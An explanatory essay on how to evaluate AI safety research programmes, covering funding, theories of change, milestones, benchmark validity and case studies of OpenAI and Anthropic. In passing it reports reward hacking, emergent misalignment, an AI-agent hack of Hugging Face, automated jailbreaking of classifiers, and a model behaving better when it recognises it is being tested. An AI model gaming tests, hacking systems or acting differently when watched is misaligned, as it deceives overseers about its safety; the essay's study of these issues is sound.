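# How to judge whether AI safety research programmes are achieving their aims

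## What are AI safety research programmes for, and what does evaluating one involve?

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Some of it is technical, such as work on training methods that keep a model from deceiving its users, and some concerns how companies and governments should manage the technology. Alignment research is a narrower, technical part of the field. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes its aim in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as AI that does what people mean it to do, causes no harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that the system must stay acceptably compatible with human values in the worst case, under deliberate attack, and in situations unlike those it met in training.

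Programme evaluation means finding out whether an organised effort works. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the handbook British civil servants use for this, defines evaluation as a systematic assessment of an intervention's design, implementation and outcomes. Evaluation covers how staff delivered the programme (process evaluation), what difference the programme made (impact evaluation) and whether the benefits justified the cost (value for money evaluation). AI researchers more often use "evaluation" for a test they run on a model. Such tests can provide evidence about a programme, but a funder cannot tell from a model's score whether its money produced that score.

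### Four things one can evaluate

"Programme" can mean a funder's portfolio, a research agenda, a training scheme or a laboratory team, and the question changes with the unit.

A portfolio is the full set of grants that one funder makes. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has the largest in AI safety. A portfolio can do well even if many of its grants achieve nothing, so an evaluator asks whether the grants together did enough good.

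A research agenda is a line of work that takes a particular approach to a particular problem. In AI control, for example, researchers look for ways to stop a model from doing damage even if it has bad aims. Several teams can pursue the same agenda, and it can outlast all of them. Someone evaluating an agenda wants to know whether the approach helps solve the problem, whoever is following it.

Training schemes mainly produce trained people. BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, teaches newcomers about AI safety. To judge its courses, an evaluator would look at what participants did afterwards and whether they would have done it without the course.

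A laboratory team has its own staff, leadership and computing budget, and it can switch research agendas. Resolution is a new laboratory team led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

In practice the units overlap. Resolution is a team, but its main grant is part of Coefficient Giving's portfolio, and it has a small budget for its own grants. BlueDot began making grants in 2026. A verdict on one unit does not carry over to another, because a very good team can spend years on an agenda that fails, and an agenda that a mediocre team works on can still succeed through the work of others.

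### How much money is involved

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The head of this grantmaking expects the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million, slightly more than all of 2025.

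Other funders are growing too, though the figures are softer. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives these estimates for the larger ones:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
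| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Including the smaller funders, the totals are roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both are best guesses. The Longview forecast, for example, comes from doubling the growth in a figure on its website between the end of 2025 and June 2026. Some money also appears twice because one funder passed it to another. The table puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total about $50 million above the funder's own number because the two counts cover different sets of grants. Someone evaluating "the portfolio" first has to decide which grants belong to it.

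Governments spend less. The Alignment Project, a fund led by UK AISI, opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million and drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them and made 60 awards. The first round came to over £27 million, or about £450,000 a project, and the fund says its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that a government-funded programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, put $2.4 million into 12 projects in its first year.

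### From inputs to impact

Evaluators usually describe a programme as a chain from inputs to impact. Inputs are the resources, activities are the work people do with them, outputs are what that work directly produces, outcomes are the early and medium-term changes that follow, and impact is the long-term result. The UK government counts activities among the inputs. *Evaluation of International Development Interventions*, from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, follows the OECD in treating them as a separate link. Separating activities from inputs is more useful for research, because two teams with the same budget may do very different work.

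A small alignment project illustrates the chain. Developers often "fine-tune" a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and some of those examples contain behaviour that nobody wants. A model may learn from them to write code that passes the tests it can see and fails on every other input. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task. Cleaning up the examples can be expensive. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried a cheaper method. They kept the bad examples but changed the instructions to ask explicitly for code that works only on the visible tests. The idea is that the model learns to cheat on request, so the training does less to make it cheat unasked. When the researchers later tested models without that request, the unwanted behaviour was less common.

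The inputs here were the time of eleven researchers and some computing power. The activities were writing the altered instructions, fine-tuning models on them and testing the results. The outputs were a paper, a technique and a rule of thumb for choosing instructions. The rule is that the instructions that most strongly bring out the bad behaviour before training protect best against it when used during training. An intermediate outcome would be a developer using the technique on a model it releases, and a later one would be that model cheating less. The impact, if any, would be a lower chance of serious harm from AI.

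Each step in this chain rests on an assumption, and evaluators call the stated chain and its assumptions a theory of change. One assumption in the example is that a model which behaves well in the usual tests will also behave well elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Its experiments concern a related problem, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Earlier work had found that using a system prompt during training to tell the model it was "a malicious, evil assistant" reduced the problem under standard tests. The new study trained eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 this way and then varied the system prompt at test time. The models misbehaved under several of the prompts, including a benign one.

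This does not overturn the measurements of Wichers and colleagues, who worked mostly on other behaviours. But an evaluator who recorded "reduces misalignment in standard tests" in late 2025, and treated that as most of the progress needed to make models safer, would have had to revise the entry by April 2026. The research had produced a real result, but it was still unclear how much that result improved safety.

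Public reports often blur the distinction between inputs, activities, outputs and impact. Davidson's article has "impact" in its title, but the numbers it highlights (55 experts, 12 projects and $2.4 million invested) are inputs and activities. It also describes some outputs, including a study of the reliability of 11 leading AI models. One year is too short for much else, so the problem is the word "impact" more than the programme. Coefficient Giving is more careful, calling the dollar figures in its post a proxy and adding that the goal "isn't to move money".

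### The counterfactual

Suppose a developer adopts inoculation prompting and its models do cheat less. To credit the project with this, an evaluator has to ask what would have happened if the project had never existed. That imagined alternative is the counterfactual, and the programme's effect is the difference between the two:

effect = result with the programme − result without the programme

An evaluator can observe only the first term and must estimate the second, for example from a similar group that the programme did not reach. The UK government uses this comparison to distinguish evaluation from what it calls benefits management, which tracks whether the hoped-for changes occur but not what caused them.

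For inoculation prompting, the second term may be large. The insecure-code experiments that *Conditional misalignment* re-examined came from a separate 2025 study of the same technique. If Wichers and colleagues had worked on something else that year, developers might well have heard of the idea anyway, perhaps a little later. The project's effect would then be that developers could use the technique sooner, plus any findings the other study lacked. That is valuable, but much less than inventing inoculation prompting.

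An estimate of impact also depends on whose absence one imagines. If one funder had refused a grant and another had stepped in, the research would have gone ahead anyway. In that case, the first funder's money changed only what the second funder did with the money it saved.

### Improving a programme and deciding its future

People evaluate programmes for two main purposes. According to an evaluation blog at Oregon State University, Michael Scriven named them in the late 1960s. Formative evaluation provides information for improving a programme, and summative evaluation helps someone decide whether to adopt, continue or expand it. *Types of evaluations*, from the Norwegian aid agency Norad, links formative evaluation to learning and summative evaluation to accountability. The two pairs don't always match. The UK government also divides evaluation into learning and accountability, but it lists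 the decision to continue or stop a programme under learning, and limits accountability to showing the public and Parliament what their money achieved.

The same evidence can serve both purposes, but people supply it differently for each. A team has good reason to report its failed experiments when it expects advice, but a reason to withhold them when it expects a decision on its next grant.

Decisions about whether to continue a programme also tend to come before its research has had time to produce outcomes. Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving is worth $160 million, of which $108 million is firm. The remaining $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the team needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. These conditions on inputs may well be sensible for research that could take years, but meeting them will give little indication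 of whether the research is any good.

The Alignment Project is a similar case. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, announced the first awards and a second round for that summer. The Alignment Project's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The 60 projects were at most months old, so their results can hardly have caused the change.

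### What makes AI safety hard to evaluate

AI safety programmes aim to prevent harm, which makes their success hard to confirm. If no AI system causes a catastrophe in the next twenty years, that alone wouldn't show whether the research prevented one, the danger was smaller than researchers feared, or somebody else's precautions worked. Navaie calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem" and points out that a 99.9% success rate, excellent in most of AI, could hide the one failure that matters. Aviation regulators face a similar problem and set a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but they have accident records and understand how aircraft fail. AI has neither advantage, and a model may also behave well because it is being tested. Smaller accidents do happen, such as the multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by OpenAI agents in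 2026. They provide some evidence, but a rise in accidents could mean either worse safety or more AI in use.

Credit is also hard to assign, because many organisations contribute to each result. The Alignment Project names sixteen backers, and if each reported all 60 projects as its own, the reports would add up to 960 projects. Funding can be double-counted too. The £5.6 million that the British government counts from OpenAI is presumably the same money as the $7.5 million that OpenAI counts in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. FAR.AI, a research organisation, names five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Each could truthfully say that it funded FAR.AI's later findings, even though it could not say how much of that research would be missing without its share. Results also depend on the researchers whose earlier work a project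 used, and on the developers who have to adopt a method before it protects anyone.

Researchers also disagree about what progress would look like. Resolution's founders hold that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and the team's grant announcement contrasts theory with "empirical metric climbing". By that standard, inoculation prompting, a technique whose support comes from test results, counts for rather little. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years, and wants methods that developers can use now, might rank it above theoretical work. Resolution would count finding out why alignment is hard as a success, while a funder that had paid for a working method might count the same finding as a failure. The field is also broad enough that two evaluators could agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about whether it had advanced AI safety. CIFAR's programme,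 for example, includes algorithmic bias and deepfakes as well as loss of human control.

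## How can a distant aim be turned into results that can be checked sooner?

Since funders can't wait for impact, evaluators look at the earlier results that are meant to lead to it. A theory of change helps identify these results if it is detailed enough that events could prove it wrong. "Understanding models better will make AI safer" is too vague to be proved wrong.

Planners usually work backwards from the final aim. They ask what would have to happen just before it, and repeat the question until the answer is something the team could do this year. Planning forwards is easier but less useful, because a team can nearly always think of some route from its current work to a good outcome. The planners then write down the assumption behind each step and choose an indicator that would show whether the step has happened. Finally, the team must set a date, a threshold and a description of failure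 before any results come in, because afterwards it could interpret almost any result as progress.

### An example: auditing models before release

Suppose a team starts work in January 2027 on a method for auditing AI models, which means searching them for hidden faults, such as a habit of deceiving users. The final aim is to lower the chance of serious harm. Audits can help with that only if they sometimes change what a developer releases, so developers must run them on models they are about to release. Developers will do that only if the method works on unfamiliar models and for people who didn't invent it, and before that the team has to get it to work at all.

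One way to test this is to plant faults in some models and see whether auditors can find them. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test its own techniques this way. The thresholds and dates below are invented, but a real plan would need equally definite ones.

| Step | Assumption | Indicator and threshold | By | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method works in the laboratory | Planted faults resemble faults that arise in ordinary training | In a blind test on 20 models, the team flags at least 8 of the 10 with a planted fault and at most 1 of the 10 without | December 2027 | Either number falls short, or existing audits do as well |
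| Other people can use it | It does not depend on its inventors' skill or on one kind of model | An outside team reaches the same scores on a newer, larger model | June 2028 | The outsiders need the inventors' help |
| Developers adopt it | It is quick and cheap enough to run before a release | Two developers report its results for every major release over six months | June 2029 | Developers only try it out |
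| An audit changes a release decision | Managers will accept a delay because of a bad result | A developer delays, retrains or restricts a model, citing a fault its other checks had missed | June 2030 | A developer learns of a serious fault and releases the model unchanged |

An auditor who flipped a coin for each model would pass the laboratory test about once in 1,700 attempts, so a pass is unlikely to be luck. A comparison with the audit that developers already have would be more relevant.

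The table has no row for the final aim because that aim has no usable indicator. Under the last row, the step counts as neither a success nor a failure if audits find no serious faults by 2030. That result could mean that developers have become better at training models, or that the method misses the faults that matter. Repeating the planted-fault test on current models would help to distinguish these explanations.

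Parts of this chain already exist. *Alignment is not solved*, by Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike, describes automated audits in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model grades the result. While developing its Claude Opus 4.5 model, Anthropic also removed training data that had made the model prone to suspect it was being tested, and the finished model was both less suspicious and better behaved. This was a change in a training decision, although Leike does not attribute it to an audit. Outside auditors are also gaining closer access to models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

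Safety evidence can also stop work at a developer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards. An auditing programme could claim little credit for this, because the pause followed the Hugging Face hack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, not an alignment audit. An indicator that counted every delayed model would have given the programme credit for both delays.

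### How much a milestone can tell a funder

Meeting a milestone is good news only to the extent that a failing programme would have missed it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

P(on track | met) = P(met | on track) × P(on track) ÷ P(met)

Suppose a funder gives the auditing programme a 30% chance of being on track, meaning that its method would eventually change release decisions. Suppose also that 80% of on-track programmes meet the next milestone, compared with 40% of other programmes. Out of 100 such programmes, 30 would be on track, and 24 of those would meet the milestone. Of the other 70, 28 would meet it. On-track programmes would therefore account for 24 of the 52 successes, or about 46%.

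General progress in AI might carry a programme past the milestone 70% of the time even if its own ideas were worthless. "An audit takes less than a day" could be one such milestone, since the models that run the audits keep getting faster. In that case, 49 of the 70 programmes with worthless ideas would also meet it, and success would raise the funder's estimate only to 24 out of 73, or about 33%.

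| Met if on track | Met if not on track | Chance of being on track after meeting it | After missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| 80% | 70% | 33% | 22% |
| 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |

The bottom row describes a hard milestone. Half of the programmes that are on track miss it, but meeting it is much stronger evidence that a programme is on track than meeting either of the others. If a team picks only milestones it is sure to meet whether or not its main idea works, its funder learns almost nothing when it meets them.

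Several milestones that are each weak evidence of eventual success can together be stronger evidence. Suppose a programme has an 80% chance of reaching a milestone if it will eventually succeed, and a 40% chance if it won't. Reaching two independent milestones of this kind would raise the estimated chance of success from 30% to about 63%. But milestones in AI are often not independent, because one improvement in the underlying models can be enough to reach several at once.

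All of these percentages are judgements, and two sensible people could easily disagree about whether 40% or 70% is right for a given milestone. Writing them down early still helps, because the team then has to ask how often a failing programme would reach the milestone anyway.

A good intermediate outcome is a step towards the final aim that would probably not happen if the programme were off track. It should come early enough to affect a funding decision, and somebody outside the team should be able to check it. Ideally, failing to reach it would also show which assumption was wrong. A published paper does poorly on most of these criteria, since teams publish plenty of papers on agendas that are making no progress. An outside team passing the blind test is a much better intermediate outcome.

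### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) set the goal of solving the core technical challenges in four years. The team planned to first build an automated researcher about as good at alignment work as a human, and then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its efforts. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

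This was unusually specific for a company announcement. A footnote gave a test of success, which included convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, who then led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave earlier milestones. He said that by mid-2025 the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work was engineering. By mid-2026 it should be mostly done building that researcher. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it failed. He also said that if AI progress was slow and no model was good enough to do the research, the project would take longer, but the problem would be less urgent.

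The team didn't last long enough to reach any of these dates. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, when it had about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Inputs such as computing power are normally the easiest part of a plan to measure, but one of these people said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

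A programme can fail because nobody carried out the plan or because the plan was wrong. Superalignment's collapse is mostly evidence that OpenAI did not carry out its plan, and weak evidence about whether an automated researcher could align superintelligence. People are still pursuing that agenda. Leike now writes that such a researcher is "in sight", but calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. With about seven months of the original four years left, the footnote's test is far from being met.

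OpenAI has since set itself the goals of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher, which could also do alignment research, by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met the first goal, according to its own measurements. These are real milestones for AI capability but weak ones for alignment. The intern speeds up research of every kind, so OpenAI would very likely have built it even if its alignment work had been going badly. That puts the intern milestone close to the 70% case above.

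### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is closer to what an evaluator would ask for. It began in February 2026 with eight goals, each with a target date and several with a stated level of confidence. Anthropic logs every change and keeps the old wording in *Previous goals* (2026), so outsiders can compare what the company said it would do with what it later said it had done.

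One goal concerned red-teaming, or attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate screening models, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also pays outsiders, through a bug bounty, to find jailbreaks, or ways past those safeguards. In February it said that by 1 January 2027 it would build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty's participants together. It would then report whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success, because this was a research problem.

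It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. An automated system had competed with bounty participants from between April and September, on eight questions and against three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied with it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

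Anthropic wrote the goal, built the system, ran the bounties and judged the result. It put no number on "more substantial in aggregate". The comparison used only biological weapons classifiers, although the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. The score was 23 wins and a draw, so a stricter judge would probably have agreed about the part Anthropic tested. But outsiders will have little to check until the company publishes the fuller account it has promised. The contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) list external review under the company's risk reports, not the roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the roadmap's goals as non-binding.

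Automated attackers improve as models improve, so reaching the milestone may be partly due to general progress. The system is also an output, which makes misuse harder only if Anthropic uses the jailbreaks it finds to strengthen the classifiers.

The other goals had mixed fates:

| Goal in February 2026 | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April; follow-up goals "broadly achieved" |
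| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as done on 8 July; two new goals replaced it |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Match the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
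| Monitor internal AI development closely | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

Anthropic met four goals and openly missed none, but three of the four required it to start projects, write a report or publish proposals, which were largely within its own control. The follow-up security work was harder. Anthropic moved one deadline from May to September so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements, and then left out the physical controls it had planned to simulate. It explained both changes in public.

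The retired goal was the only one listed under alignment. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the company's public statement of how the model should behave. It had also planned to test its arguments that Claude is aligned by trying its methods on deliberately misaligned models. In October it reported that it had done less of this testing than intended. The data check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It then retired the goal, 18 days after the target date, to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment.

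Dropping a check that finds nothing may be sensible, but this one could have found nothing either because the data was clean or because the check was weak. It looked only for problems that Claude itself could detect. Planting some bad examples in the data would have helped to show which explanation was right. The goal also had no stated condition for failure, so Anthropic could call it retired instead of missed. The roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic thinks AI might automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by then.

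The confidence levels are hard to check because "moderate" might mean 50% or 75%. Anthropic had moderate confidence both in the red-teaming goal it met and in much of the alignment goal it retired. If it gave percentages, readers could eventually check whether about 70% of the goals it called 70% likely succeeded, though this would take more than eight goals.

### Discoveries that nobody planned

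Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objects to this way of choosing research. In December 2025 an interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, explained how it chose problems by their theory of change. Ngo replied that such reasoning steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories, and that considering only plans that might bring results within ten years would have been even worse. A comment on an earlier essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, made much the same point using Galileo and electricity.

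In the discussion that followed, Ngo distinguished scientific work from engineering that tries to make models better aligned, and from work mainly useful for persuading politicians or company leaders. Ngo wants more scientific work because it might explain something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, researchers would know they had a solution before they had to rely on it. Ngo accepts that engineering could reduce the risk, but thinks this would depend on luck and that engineering can also do harm.

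Defenders of incremental work replied that most progress comes from what Ngo was calling engineering, a label that covers much of academic science. They didn't expect any one method to "solve" alignment, but they thought that either AI control or monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of it beforehand. They also saw at least a 10% chance that any part of the field, including the scientific part, makes things worse. Another participant asked whether open-ended curiosity had also got humanity into its present trouble with AI.

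Ngo is right that requiring every project to name its eventual use would have excluded some of the best science ever done. But Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and a funder would also need to know how many curious people found nothing, which these examples don't show. If Anthropic's early-2027 scenario is even roughly right, a discovery that goes unused for thirty years will also come too late to help with the first very powerful systems.

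A participant in the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* takes a middle position, arguing that research doesn't need a careful plan worked back from the final aim. It should, however, have either a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful or a regular check against reality, such as whether it is getting better at a task over time. That seems about the right standard for a funder to use. Newton had no theory of change, but his work would have met this standard because other people could check his predictions about the planets.

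Ngo's objection therefore applies mainly to research whose uses nobody can name yet. The clearest examples are agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, and interpretability research that tries to explain how neural networks work in general. An evaluator of such research could leave out adoption and release decisions and look for scientific results, such as a theory that correctly predicts an experiment's result before anyone runs it.

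The objection is much weaker against the auditing programme, red-teaming or AI control, because the people doing that work already know what they want it for. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. Its purpose is equally clear, so a team working on it could write a theory of change quickly, but could then disagree for months about which indicator to use. Anthropic researchers class scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to problems with public benchmarks, while Leike, at the same company, lists it among the areas where researchers can already measure progress.

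## Do better scores on safety tests show that AI has become safer?

Scores on safety benchmarks are the easiest indicator of progress to get. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and anyone with access to a model can usually run one quickly. If a funder pays for research on honesty and next year's models score higher on an honesty test, the research seems to have worked.

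Whether better scores show that AI has become safer depends partly on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its designers say it measures. Nobody can observe honesty directly, for example, so designers pick something they can observe, such as whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Models might do better on such a test because they have become more honest, or just because they know more facts, which developers would have taught them anyway.

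### Safety scores and general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely common safety benchmarks follow general ability. Their title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They worked in four steps:

1. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
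2. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They calculated the table's first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. Each model's value on it became its capability score.
4. They ran the models on each safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher meant safer, and correlated them with the capability scores.

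If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, then:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The single number for general ability accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. The correlation in the last step was Spearman's, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on safety as on capability, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is higher than that is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark.

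| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in scalable oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
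| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A team that reported a better TruthfulQA score for this year's model than for last year's would have shown very little about whether its work had helped, since a larger model would probably have scored better anyway. But more capable models did worse on sycophancy tests, so an improvement there would have needed an explanation other than capability.

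The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

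0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

The second model looks much better calibrated only because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and Brier scores on a large knowledge test. The correlation fell to 0.20 when they used a metric that isolates calibration error.

### What later studies found

These figures describe models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are long out of date, and some of the tests are now used differently. The 2024 study classed GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, as a scalable oversight benchmark and found that it had a correlation of 0.78 with capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA to measure capability.

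The general finding has largely held up. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, though, the more capable models did worse. One question in BBQ, a test of bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and we can't tell which from the accuracy score. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers publish for a new model.

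Safety tests with the same stated subject also often disagreed with one another. This may be because a word like "bias" covers several different things, so Desai and colleagues don't treat the disagreement as proof that the tests are bad. But a test's format was a better predictor than its subject of which other tests it would agree with. Tests that use a language model as the judge tended to agree with each other whatever their subject.

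The link between safety scores and capability is less settled for agents, meaning models that take actions with software tools. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 between capability and resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the sample from 21 models to about 40, the correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34. Both changes were within the margin of error, and I would not base a funding decision on any of these four correlations.

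### Why a correlation does not settle who deserves credit

Safety research could be improving safety scores even if their correlation with capability were 0.9. More capable models usually come out later, after developers have had time to do more safety work on them. Suppose a company releases three models, each more capable than the last and given more honesty training. Honesty scores will then rise along with capability even if the training caused the whole increase.

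Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Most safety training happens at that later stage. Among base models, the correlation with capability was still 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.64 for MT-Bench, so capability itself probably explains much of the link for those two tests.

A very successful programme could raise the correlation between safety scores and capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the 2024 study, describes the ideal as finding training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If every developer adopted such a method, each new model would be safer as well as more capable, and the research would have caused the high correlation.

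The correlations are therefore more useful for choosing which problems to work on than for judging past work. A funder can probably leave a problem to the developers if it shrinks whenever models improve, but someone needs to work on a problem that grows as they improve. These correlations can change, since TruthfulQA scores followed capability less closely among weaker models.

### From a score to actual harm

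A test can be independent of capability and still be a poor guide to harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, covering subjects from toxic language to jailbreaks. They coded each one by hand for which kinds of risk it covers, how it quantifies risk, and how its measure connects to the world outside the test.

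The review found that only 79 of the benchmarks (38%) based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or standard. It also found that 170 (81%) covered only known risks that the designers had specified in advance, 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, and 143 (68%) used single exchanges with a model. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

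Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative, and designers can cite a regulation and still build a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. The 38% is best read as the share of designers who gave some outside reason for their definition of safety, not the share of benchmarks that measure safety correctly.

The review includes a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but Yu and colleagues estimated that the OpenAI model could do about 14 times as much harm, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on rough assumptions about usage, but models with the same failure rate can clearly do different amounts of harm.

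### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 "honeypots", invented situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, it could delete evidence of its own misconduct without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the situations, compared with about 11% for the previous model, Sonnet 4.

The model also remarked in over 80% of them that the situation looked like a test. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns in its internal activity that went with recognising a test, and suppressed them while it worked. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that misbehaviour rose to 8–9% under the most effective version of this suppression, though most versions gave between 0% and 5%. Suppressing randomly chosen patterns produced no misbehaviour,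 so the increase probably wasn't just caused by disturbing the model.

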